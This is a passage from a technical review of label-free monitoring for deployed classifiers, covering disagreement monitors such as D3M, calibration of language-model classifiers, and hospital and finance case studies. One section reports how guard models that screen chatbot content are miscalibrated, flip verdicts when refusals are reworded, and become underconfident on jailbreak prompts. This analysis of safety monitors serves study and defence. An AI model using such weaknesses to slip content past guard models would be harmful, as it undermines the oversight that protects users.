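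The test is burdensome to run because every batch requires new training and access to the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep on the monitoring machine. It is also sensitive to the length of training. In one experiment, ten small training steps separated old from new photographs almost perfectly, but after too many steps the classifiers learned to disagree on everything, including familiar photographs, and the test became useless. A model family that is too flexible causes similar trouble because it can fit the old data and still disagree with the deployed classifier on inputs that are only slightly different.

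### D3M: sampling disagreement from one classifier

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace this training with random draws from a single network. Their monitor, D3M, works as follows:

1. Train a network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each input a normal distribution over its raw scores. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest average probability under this distribution.
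2. Take a batch of familiar inputs that the network didn't see in training. For each input, draw one set of raw scores, turn it into probabilities, and draw a label at random using those probabilities.
3. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the batch where the drawn label differs from the classifier's answer. Repeat the draws 5,000 times and keep the maximum disagreement rate.
4. Do this for 1,000 familiar batches and store the 1,000 maximum rates as a reference.
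5. In use, compute the maximum rate for each new batch. For a false alarm rate of 10%, raise an alarm if it reaches the top 10% of the reference.

Nguyen and colleagues sample a label from the class probabilities instead of taking the most probable class, because draws from the last layer alone nearly always have the same top class. They can also flatten the probabilities with a temperature above 1 to get more varied labels.

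With a temperature of 1, the method is closer to a confidence alarm than its name suggests. According to its formulas, the method draws the scores separately for each input, so a drawn label differs from the classifier's answer with probability 1 − s, where s is the maximum predicted probability of the averaged output. The expected disagreement rate of one set of draws is exactly 1 minus the batch's mean confidence. The variance of the scores affects this expected rate only through s.

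For example, if 50 inputs all have a confidence of 0.90, one set of draws gives 5 disagreements on average, and the maximum over 5,000 sets is typically about 14, a disagreement rate of 28%. If the confidence falls to 0.80, the typical maximum rises to about 21, or 42%. At this setting, D3M mostly detects a fall in confidence, with confidence averaged over the uncertain last layer.

### Detection rates with 50 inputs

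Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods on three changes known to reduce accuracy. One was the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. In another, a classifier trained on heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary received patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The last used images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital that had not supplied training data. The table gives detection rates for batches of 50 at a significance level of 10%:

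| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Heart patients | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift test on the classifier's outputs | 12% | 46% | 87% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a deep ensemble's entropy | 68% | 64% | 82% |
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 4% | 98% | 59% |
| Detectron | 83% | 82% | 96% |
| D3M | 74% | 69% | 99% |

Detectron was the most dependable, and D3M came fairly close without new training. The classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones was excellent on the heart patient data, but it detected fewer of the CIFAR-10.1 batches than flagging 10% of batches at random would have.

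D3M's results for heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten trainings of the same system, so one hospital might get a good monitor and another a poor one after training it the same way. D3M did much better with larger batches, detecting 99% of the changed batches of heart patients and of CIFAR-10.1 photographs when each batch had 200 inputs.

Two choices in the comparison favour D3M. The researchers picked its settings partly for a high detection rate on these changes, which an operator can't do for a change that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only training runs whose false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%, and replaced the others. An operator could copy this second step, since it needs no changed data. The table may also understate Detectron's performance, because Ginsberg reports its 83% on CIFAR-10.1 at a stricter level of 5%.

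None of the eight methods simply raises an alarm when the deployed classifier's average maximum probability falls. The results show that looking for disagreement beats several general tests for changed data when there are few inputs, but they don't show whether it beats this simplest confidence alarm. That comparison is especially necessary because D3M is closely related to mean confidence.

Kalita and Singh compared the maximum probability with a consistency score as alarms for corrupted pictures. They chose each threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of unchanged cases left unflagged, was 94% for the maximum probability and 72% for the consistency score. The maximum probability was also better for estimating accuracy on corrupted pictures. The average thresholded estimate was off by 4.9 points with the maximum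 probability and 12.4 points with the consistency score.

### Hospital patients over time and across ages

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The classifier predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using about 900 features such as laboratory results from the first 48 hours. Each batch contained 200 patients, and the significance level was 5%.

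In the first test, they trained the classifier on patients admitted before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year up to the end of 2021. The patients changed somewhat, with the share who died ranging from 2.95% to 4.50%, but the classifier's performance hardly changed, so any alarm was false. D3M had a low false alarm rate, while the other methods raised more false alarms. This would be expected, since D3M responds only to a rise in disagreement, while general shift tests also react to changes that leave the classifier as confident as before.

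A monitor could pass that test by never raising an alarm, so the second test used a change that reduced the classifier's performance. The researchers trained the classifier on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in more and more patients over 85. The older patients were almost ten times as likely to die (7.82% against 0.82%), and performance fell clearly as their share grew. D3M and all the other methods detected the change, so D3M's advantage in these records was that it avoided false alarms.

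### When disagreement means lost accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues support D3M with a theoretical analysis of an idealised version. They define a shift as deteriorating if at least one model in the deployed classifier's family is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the old inputs and disagrees with the classifier more often on the new inputs than on the old.

If the correct labels haven't changed and the model family contains the true labelling rule, every loss of accuracy meets this definition, because the true rule's disagreement with f is f's error. But the definition also covers cases without any loss, because f may be right on the new inputs while the model that disagrees with it is wrong.

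The researchers try to close this gap by showing that disagreement does imply lost accuracy if it rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs. But this condition can't hold for any real shift. Two models disagree on a fixed set of inputs, and the probability of any set can change by at most the total variation distance, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. An alarm from the idealised monitor therefore means that accuracy may have fallen, and finding out whether it has still requires labels.

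The idealised monitor can also miss a deteriorating shift, because it compares only the largest disagreement on each set of inputs. Suppose one model disagrees with f on 6% of old inputs and 2% of new ones, while another disagrees on 1% of old inputs and 5% of new ones. The second model makes the shift deteriorating by definition, but the largest disagreement has fallen from 6% to 5%, so the monitor raises no alarm, even with larger batches.

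A more accurate classifier makes this failure less likely. Two models that are each wrong on at most 2% of the old inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them. The model with 6% disagreement would then no longer qualify, and the 5% disagreement on the new inputs would exceed the 4% limit.

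## Tests on language models used as classifiers

An operator can also build a classifier by asking a language model to choose from a list of classes. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token it knows. Because it has no output layer with one score per class, the operator has to convert the token probabilities into class probabilities before monitoring the model's confidence.

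### Reading probabilities from the label words

Operators usually choose labels that are single tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or A, B and C. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) ends the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", so that the next token should be a label, and applies softmax to the labels' logits alone. This is the same as dividing each label's probability by the sum of all the labels' probabilities.

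Suppose the next token is "safe" with probability 0.036 and "unsafe" with probability 0.004. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.90 and 0.10. The monitor records a confidence of 90%, although the model gave 96% of its probability to other tokens, perhaps because it was about to refuse or to begin a full sentence. The rescaled figure means only that "safe" is nine times as probable as "unsafe". A model that gave the labels 0.90 and 0.10 before rescaling would produce the same record.

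The operator can store the total probability of the labels separately from the rescaled confidence, which may not change at all even if the total falls from 0.99 to 0.04 after someone edits the prompt. Sometimes the missing probability is on a variant of a label, such as "Safe" with a capital letter, and the operator can add that variant's probability to the total.

Some commercial interfaces return only part of the list of token probabilities. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose interfaces returned the 20 most probable tokens. A label outside the top 20 can't be more probable than the twentieth token. If "safe" has probability 0.036, "unsafe" is not on the list, and the twentieth token has probability 0.004, the rescaled confidence in "safe" is at least 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.004) = 90%.

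### Labels that follow a chain of reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the label's probability then depends on that reasoning. After a sentence like "so the customer is asking about a late parcel", almost no label except "delivery" fits, so "delivery" gets a probability near one even if the reasoning was unsound.

Suppose the model would conclude "delivery" in 70 of 100 runs on the same email and "billing" in the other 30, each time giving the label a probability of 0.99. The average probability of "delivery" over the 100 runs is about 0.70. A monitor that uses a single run records 0.99, even if that run produced "billing".

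Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured label probabilities in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 64 answers for each item in a set of common-sense questions and a set of content-moderation cases. The label's probability was above 0.99 in about 95% to 99.9% of the answers, depending on the model and the task.

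Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question, where it had reached a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to one. They conclude that the label only restates the conclusion already in the reasoning. An alarm based on the label's probability would mostly track how clearly the model states its conclusions.

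### When the provider hides token probabilities

If the interface returns only text, the operator can run the same input several times and count the answers. If 14 of 20 runs return "delivery", the estimated probability is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. This also works for reasoning models, because each run generates new reasoning. Twenty runs cost 20 times as much as one, and they measure the spread of one model's answers, whereas an ensemble would compare models with different weights.

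The operator can also ask the model how confident it is, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, and work from 2024 in which it tended to be too high. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions. Stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.8%, only slightly better than the 29.6% for the probability of the answer's own tokens. They had picked the best of ten prompts for eliciting stated confidence, so poor wording probably doesn't explain the high error.

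### What further training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training, usually supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning that rewards good answers.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is usually cited for the claim that post-training harms calibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made their calibration worse even where accuracy improved. Some early results were still encouraging. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The paper suggested that calibration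 may improve with scale.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found no such link between size and calibration in base models. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 answers, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters.

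Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training penalty, −ln p. If a model has 70% confidence in a group of answers but only 60% of them are right, its average penalty is 0.696, counting only whether the favoured answer is right. Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but have only partial proofs that training makes these improvements.

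The theory doesn't predict good calibration for models trained on rewards, or for models that reason before answering and so can't foresee their own answer. The experiments mostly fit the theory. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one trained further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were also miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even when it appeared in only a modest share of the 50 runs. Counting answers can therefore understate a reasoning model's reliability on the same kind of task where the label's probability overstates it.

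Yaldiz and colleagues compared the effects of training on content moderation. For the largest of their models the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.8% | 17.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.1% | 3.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.8% | 10.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration term | 88.5% | 7.1% |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement in calibration from reinforcement learning comes from higher accuracy. A model that assigned 100% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 18.2% at the accuracy in the first row and 11.2% at the accuracy in the third. Supervised fine-tuning did much better, though the comparison isn't quite fair because that version answered directly, while the reinforcement-learning version reasoned first.

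The calibration term in the last row trains the label's probability towards 100% when the answer is right and towards an equal split between the classes when it is wrong. This still leaves some overconfidence. With two classes, if answers of a certain kind are right 80% of the time, the probability that best fits these targets is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward and improved calibration without losing accuracy. When reinforcement learning does harm calibration, the cause is more likely what developers usually reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model always does better by guessing.

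### Models that screen content for safety

Guard models are language models that check users' prompts and a chatbot's answers for harmful content. Most give a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", so the operator can rescale the probabilities of the two verdicts to sum to 1 and send doubtful cases to a person. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for answers, and several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

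*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guard models on seven data sets and found average ECEs from 8.8% to 25.8%. A model's average ECE is a poor predictor of its calibration on a particular operator's traffic. Llama Guard 3, for example, had an ECE of 2.5% on one data set and 26.6% on another.

Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average, slightly below that of Llama Guard 3 (8.8% against 9.5%), but it was the best calibrated on only one of the seven data sets. Unlike the others, it hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The probability of harm is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

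The formula also assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 5% of texts were unsafe, a reported probability of 0.90 should be 0.32, even if the likelihoods were exactly right. An operator who knows the true share of unsafe texts can correct for this, as with any label shift.

A guard model's confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts a tenth at a time and found that many guards' confidence that a prompt was harmful jumped from low to nearly certain when a single phrase appeared. They also paired the same 250 harmless answers with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of answers judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but hardly at all for two models that use a separate template for judging answers. If users start sending more unsafe prompts, an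 alarm on answers may therefore go off even though the chatbot's answers are no worse than before.

Replacing the chatbot can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues tested the guards on answers from ten chatbots, and the ECE of the original Llama Guard ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%. The operator should therefore treat a new chatbot as a distribution shift for the guard.

Even the wording of a refusal matters. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give an example in which "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" had a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" had 0.41. They had a language model rephrase many answers and checked whether any version changed the verdict. For six guard models the results were:

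| Original safety score | Answers with at least one changed verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
| 0.25 or less | 36% to 75% |

A confident "unsafe" was therefore much easier to overturn than a confident "safe". Some models have round percentages in the lowest group (50%, 60%, 75%), which suggests that few answers fell in it, so those exact figures may be unreliable.

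Training the guards to give rephrased answers the same score lowered their ECE by up to 40%. Pinneri and Louizos say the gain in consistency carried over to unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, but it did so only partly. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the share of answers confidently rated safe whose verdict changed rose from 19% to 27% in those styles.

Deliberate attacks change the inputs more. On prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. With an F1 score that high, at most 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the ECE. So if both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points of the ECE came from underconfidence, the opposite of these models' usual fault. Such an attack might well set off an alarm for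 falling confidence, but the alarm wouldn't show whether the guard was still catching the prompts.

Temperature scaling helped most for judging answers. For prompts, Liu and colleagues had more success with contextual calibration, which measures a model's bias towards particular labels when the input has no content, then corrects for it. It needs no labelled examples, so an operator can apply it to a new guard immediately.

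### Entropy Sentinel

Longer answers contain more evidence than one label. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, use the probabilities of every token in an answer to estimate accuracy on a slice of traffic, such as all chemistry questions from one week. Their method has four steps:

1. At each token of the answer, compute the entropy, counting only the 20 most probable candidates.
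2. Summarise the resulting series in ten numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, five quantiles, skewness and kurtosis.
3. Train a small classifier, here a random forest, on labelled answers to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right.
4. Average its predictions over the slice.

The tests covered nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten science and mathematics benchmarks. The small classifier was trained on two benchmarks, and accuracy was estimated on the other eight. One training pair combined very easy and very hard problems (GSM8K and OlympiadBench), and the other used problems of medium difficulty (MATH and SciBench). The last column of the table comes from a separate test on chat data.

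| Model | Error in points, easy and hard training | Error in points, middling training | Correlation with a judge's scores on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 13 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 13 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 14 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 19 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 17 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 13 | 0.22 |
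| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 12 | −0.22 |

Every model did better with the easy and hard problems, probably because the small classifier then has many examples of both successes and failures. Training data mattered more than the type of classifier or the set of summary numbers. The median error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 points with four.

The estimates for whole slices were often good even when the method ranked single answers little better than chance. A small classifier that gave every answer the slice's average accuracy would have an AUROC of 50%, but its estimate for the slice would be exact. Across models and benchmarks, the AUROC explained less than 1% of the variation in slice error with one training pair and about 10% with the other. The method is therefore better suited to finding weak areas than to flagging single answers. Averaging removes only errors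 that differ from answer to answer, so a 15-point error shared by a whole slice remains however many answers the operator collects.

Average thresholded confidence, a simpler method, did at least as well as Entropy Sentinel when applied to the highest entropy in each answer. Both methods had a median error of 9 points with the easy and hard problems. With the middling problems, average thresholded confidence had a median error of 8 points and Entropy Sentinel had 14. There is therefore little reason to prefer Entropy Sentinel for questions with a right answer. However, thresholding can't use scores on a scale, because it needs answers that are either right or wrong.

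For the chat test, another language model, the judge, scored answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The requests covered 11 categories, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro predicted the average score of each category after training on the other ten. The predictions clearly followed the judge's scores for four of the nine models. With only 11 categories, even the correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.98. Ministral 3 3B had one of the smallest errors on science questions but the worst result on chat, so a good result on one kind of task does not justify trusting the method on another.

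The useful features also changed. On science questions, right answers mostly had lower entropy. On chat, average entropy correlated positively with the judge's scores for the four successful models, so the categories with less predictable wording apparently got better marks. This makes sense for creative writing, where many next words are equally good. An operator would need to train on scored examples of their own traffic and retrain after changing the prompt format or sampling settings, since either change can shift the entropies without changing quality.

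### Calibration by agreement between two answers

Repeated sampling gives useful confidences but is expensive in daily use. Zollo and colleagues move the cost to a short preparation phase that needs no labels:

1. For several hundred unlabelled questions, generate one answer each and record a score for it, such as the average probability of its tokens.
2. Generate a second answer to each question and record whether it agrees with the first.
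3. Fit a step function that never decreases, known as isotonic regression, from the score to the frequency of agreement.
4. In use, generate a single answer and convert its score with this function.

Two answers per question are enough because the operator needs only the average chance of agreement at each score, even though a second answer shows very little about any single question. Suppose 200 first answers have a score near 0.90, and the second answer agrees with the first in 124 cases. The average chance of agreement at that score is then about 62%, so the method reports a confidence of 0.62.

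The researchers tried the method on 36 combinations of model and task:

| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 19.7% | 66% |
| The same, recalibrated by agreement | 6.9% | 65% |
| Score learned from the model's internal state, then recalibrated | 8.4% | 71% |
| Agreement among 100 extra answers | 9.0% | 84% |
| Learned and recalibrated with true labels | 5.1% | 73% |

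Recalibration corrected the level of the token probabilities but not their ranking, so they were no better at identifying wrong answers. The learned score improved the ranking somewhat. Its training used four additional answers per question, and a version trained with one additional answer had a slightly lower AUROC.

The recalibrated token probability has a lower ECE than the 100-answer agreement it approximates. This can happen because a coarse score gives many different questions the same confidence, so their errors can cancel. The benefit of sampling 100 answers is visible in the AUROC.

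Calibration on one kind of question carried over only partly to another. When the researchers calibrated on one mathematics data set and tested on the other, the recalibrated token probability had an ECE of 14.0%, worse than the 10.1% without recalibration. The learned score had an ECE of 9.5%. Because the method needs no labels, an operator could partly avoid this problem by collecting new pairs of answers from current traffic.

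*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes calibrating post-trained models using unlabelled data and the base model, which is better calibrated. However, Zollo and colleagues found that confidence taken from a base model was poorly calibrated for their reasoning models.

New pairs can restore calibration only with respect to agreement. Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibration error against agreement goes to zero as the number of questions grows, if the questions come from the same distribution as those in use. The error against correctness also includes the gap between agreement and correctness, which can't be measured without labels. If a model misreads a new product name in the same way in 95 of 100 runs, the method will give those wrong answers a confidence near 0.95.

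## Records of classifiers followed over time

In most experiments so far, researchers chose a change and then tested whether a monitor detected it. In deployment, changes can overlap, and nobody records when they start. A monitor can run live, while people use the classifier and staff can act on its alarms, or in a replay, where researchers run it later on stored data. A replay can show whether a signal changed when accuracy fell, but not whether anyone would have responded.

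### Two classifiers trained once and carried forward

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, replayed two records of social media posts. One contains about 30,000 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, and its classifier predicts from a message's text whether readers will forward it a lot or a little. The other contains about 37,000 Reddit posts on climate, and its classifier predicts whether a post will get many upvotes or few. Both classifiers are simple models that use short sequences of letters. The researchers trained each on 4,000 examples, from January 2026 for Telegram and 2019 for Reddit, and never updated it.

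For each period they computed the mean uncertainty, which is 1 minus the maximum predicted probability, and compared it with the true error rate:

| Telegram, 2026 | Uncertainty | Error | Reddit | Uncertainty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 2019 | 0.241 | 0.153 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 2020 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 2021 | 0.263 | 0.318 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 2022 | 0.268 | 0.339 |
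| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 2023 | 0.268 | 0.345 |

Uncertainty rose by 3.0 points on Telegram and 2.7 on Reddit, while error rose by 21.2 and 19.2 points, respectively. On both platforms, uncertainty rose about a seventh as much as error. Uncertainty on Telegram peaked in March, but error there rose by another 7 points by May.

Shakhovska and colleagues nevertheless report a rank correlation between uncertainty and error of 0.90 for Reddit and 0.60 for Telegram. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. For n periods it is

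1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a period's rank by uncertainty and its rank by error. For Reddit, the two orders differ only in the last two years, whose uncertainties are equal to three decimals. Swapping two neighbouring ranks gives Σd² = 2 and a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The result would be the same if uncertainty had risen by 0.027 points instead of 2.7.

The comparison also covers only five periods. If all orders were equally likely, a correlation of at least 0.90 would occur by chance 4% of the time, and one of at least 0.60 about 18% of the time. Error rose in every period, so its rank correlation with the date is 1.00, higher than with either monitor. The researchers also describe their monitor as anticipating error up to six years ahead, but the Reddit comparison spans only four years, and each uncertainty figure comes from the same year's posts as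 the error beside it. The monitor gives its result before the labels arrive, but it doesn't forecast future error.

An alarm on mean confidence would probably have gone off on Telegram in February, when the mean had fallen 2.0 points since January. With two classes, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25, and the mean of 1,000 independent messages has a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The fall was therefore at least 2.5 standard errors. But it later levelled off at about 3 points, so an operator tracking it could easily have concluded that the damage had stopped.

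Estimating accuracy from these confidences would also have failed. In January the Telegram classifier was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 78.8% and an accuracy of 86.6%. By May it was overconfident, with a mean confidence of 75.8% and an accuracy of 65.4%. The difference-of-confidences method would have estimated May accuracy at 83.6%, 18 points too high. Raw average confidence was off by only 10 points because the early underconfidence offset part of the later overconfidence.

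Some of the accuracy lost between the first two periods may not be due to drift in the usual sense. A Telegram classifier trained on 300 messages was almost as accurate in February as in January (71.1% against 72.4%), but one trained on 4,000 was 10 points less accurate in February. Messages about the same events, or copied between channels, could make January unusually easy for a classifier trained on many messages from that month. Excluding January, uncertainty still rose by only 1.0 point while error rose by 10.6 points.

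The researchers also trained another model to tell each month's messages from January's. Like the first signal, its ability to separate them peaked in March. It then fell in April and May, so the texts had become somewhat more like January's again while the classifier kept getting worse. This would fit concept shift, with readers forwarding different things as the war changes, but the data don't prove it.

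Confidence was still useful for ranking messages. Across the four later months, the Telegram classifier was wrong on 29.2% of all messages, but on 18.9% of the half with the lowest estimated risk. An operator who sent the other half to human reviewers would have avoided many errors. But the error rate on the lower-risk half was still higher than the classifier's overall error rate in January.

### A haemorrhage monitor on past brain scans

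Many commercial medical products return only an answer, so a hospital has no probabilities to monitor. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) instead trained five networks of different designs to detect bleeding in brain scans, and used disagreement between these networks and a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration to flag possible errors. They tested this monitor on 2,919 past scans, which they treated as one set and didn't follow through time, so the test shows how well the monitor flags single errors but not how well it detects drift.

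| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 9% of the scans with full agreement and on 35% of the others, so disagreement helped identify errors. The published counts imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages. All five networks also missed the haemorrhage in 117 of these cases. Fang and colleagues suggest that radiologists be more confident when there is full agreement, which would be harmful in these 117 cases. Most of the 138 errors with full agreement involved very faint bleeding or features that looked very much like bleeding.

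For a positive answer, the monitor raised a flag if at most two of the five networks agreed with the product. For a negative answer, it raised one only if none agreed. The researchers compare the relative gain in accuracy from reviewing flagged scans with the false alarm rate. For positive answers, where 5% of patients have a haemorrhage, these are 38% and 0.14%. This makes the monitor look better than it is, because the gain is relative to the accuracy of the positive answers alone, while the false alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. Converting both to counts per 1,000 scans gives roughly:

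| Patients with a haemorrhage | Product's answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | haemorrhage | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | no haemorrhage | 23 | 11 |
| 5% | haemorrhage | 11 | 1 |
| 5% | no haemorrhage | 4 | 14 |

The monitor is clearly worthwhile for positive answers when haemorrhages are rare, but it is much weaker for negative answers, where a mistake is more dangerous. If 5% of patients have a haemorrhage, the product would miss about 20 haemorrhages per 1,000 scans, and the monitor would flag only 4 of them, along with 14 correct answers.

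The researchers assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error and didn't measure the effect on clinicians. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that physicians are more likely to use an AI system's output when it comes with clear confidence information. That would help with the flagged errors but could make the 138 errors with full agreement harder to catch.

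The brief also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. The team suggests tracking the level of agreement over weeks or months to detect drift. If agreement also differs between groups of patients, the level could change simply because the mix of patients did.

### Monitors inside hospitals

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a monitoring platform that Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed at two NHS hospital trusts in Britain. To simulate live use, they ran past chest X-rays (898 at one trust and 564 at the other) through two commercial AI tools. The test of D3M on the records of seven hospitals was also a replay of past data. The platform monitored the images, how often each tool reported each finding, and how often readers accepted the tools' output.

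For each finding, the study used two CUSUM charts adjusted for patients' age and sex. One tested for a doubling of the odds of a positive answer and the other for a halving. Charts for three of the first tool's findings and one of the second's gave a signal. Each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5%, and the researchers didn't correct for running many of them. With 20 findings, and so 40 charts, about two false signals would be expected, so some or all of the four may be due to chance.

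The image monitor flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual, mostly for real problems such as poor positioning. That number is not evidence of drift. The researchers had set the monitor's threshold close to the level that the most unusual tenth of these same images exceed, so it was bound to flag nearly a tenth of them.

At one trust, readers accepted the tools' output more often over time, rising from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. There was no such trend at the other trust. The readers may have learned when to trust the tools, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Luis and colleagues say they can't tell which without true labels. An operator who uses acceptance as a substitute for labels could therefore mistake less careful checking for improved accuracy.

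The platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, so the image and output records from the second trust were gone by the time the researchers extracted its data. An operator should keep these records at least until the true labels arrive, so that the outputs can be compared with the labels.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the Mayo Clinic's live monitoring of 17 of its own imaging tools, which run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of the tools outline organs or process images rather than classify, and the monitoring doesn't use confidence or variance. It is still informative because it found several problems that a confidence monitor would probably have missed.

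Two tools suddenly stopped running. In one case, technologists had renamed a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the computer system had cut off the images. A tool that receives no inputs produces no low-confidence outputs, so an alarm based on average confidence would not go off unless someone had also programmed it to respond to missing data. Counting the outputs detects this problem and takes almost no effort.

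A third tool, which outlines blood vessels in the head and neck, began to crash more often. Individual error reports showed no pattern, but an annual review traced many of the crashes to the large, thinly sliced images from a new kind of scanner. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the tool and 19 minutes with it, but the tool ran for over an hour on some of the large images before crashing.

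Clinicians' ratings are another source of evidence from live use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform for imaging models. Over 13 weeks, clinicians rated 638 results on the platform and approved of 78%. The 140 negative ratings included 41 for a missed finding and 19 for the wrong image series or side of the body.

These ratings are useful for finding particular faults but poor for estimating accuracy, because clinicians chose which results to rate and rated only 14.9% of about 4,280. The share of unsatisfactory results could be anywhere from 3%, if every unrated result was acceptable, to 88%, if every unrated result was bad. The actual share is presumably far from both extremes, but estimating it would require a random sample.

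### Fraud and credit decisions

In finance, the main difficulty is the wait for labels. Solozobov describes a second delay. Banks must test and approve a new model before using it, so six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation. Payment companies often wait at least 120 days before evaluating a fraud model.

The labels that arrive first are also unrepresentative. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 100 frauds, and investigators confirm those 60 within a day. Cardholders have to notice the other 40 themselves, and after a week they have reported 10. The classifier seems to have caught 60 of 70 frauds, or 86%, when it has caught 60%. The estimate will fall for weeks as more reports come in, even if the classifier hasn't changed. An operator should therefore compare this month's one-week figure with last month's one-week figure, not with a final result.

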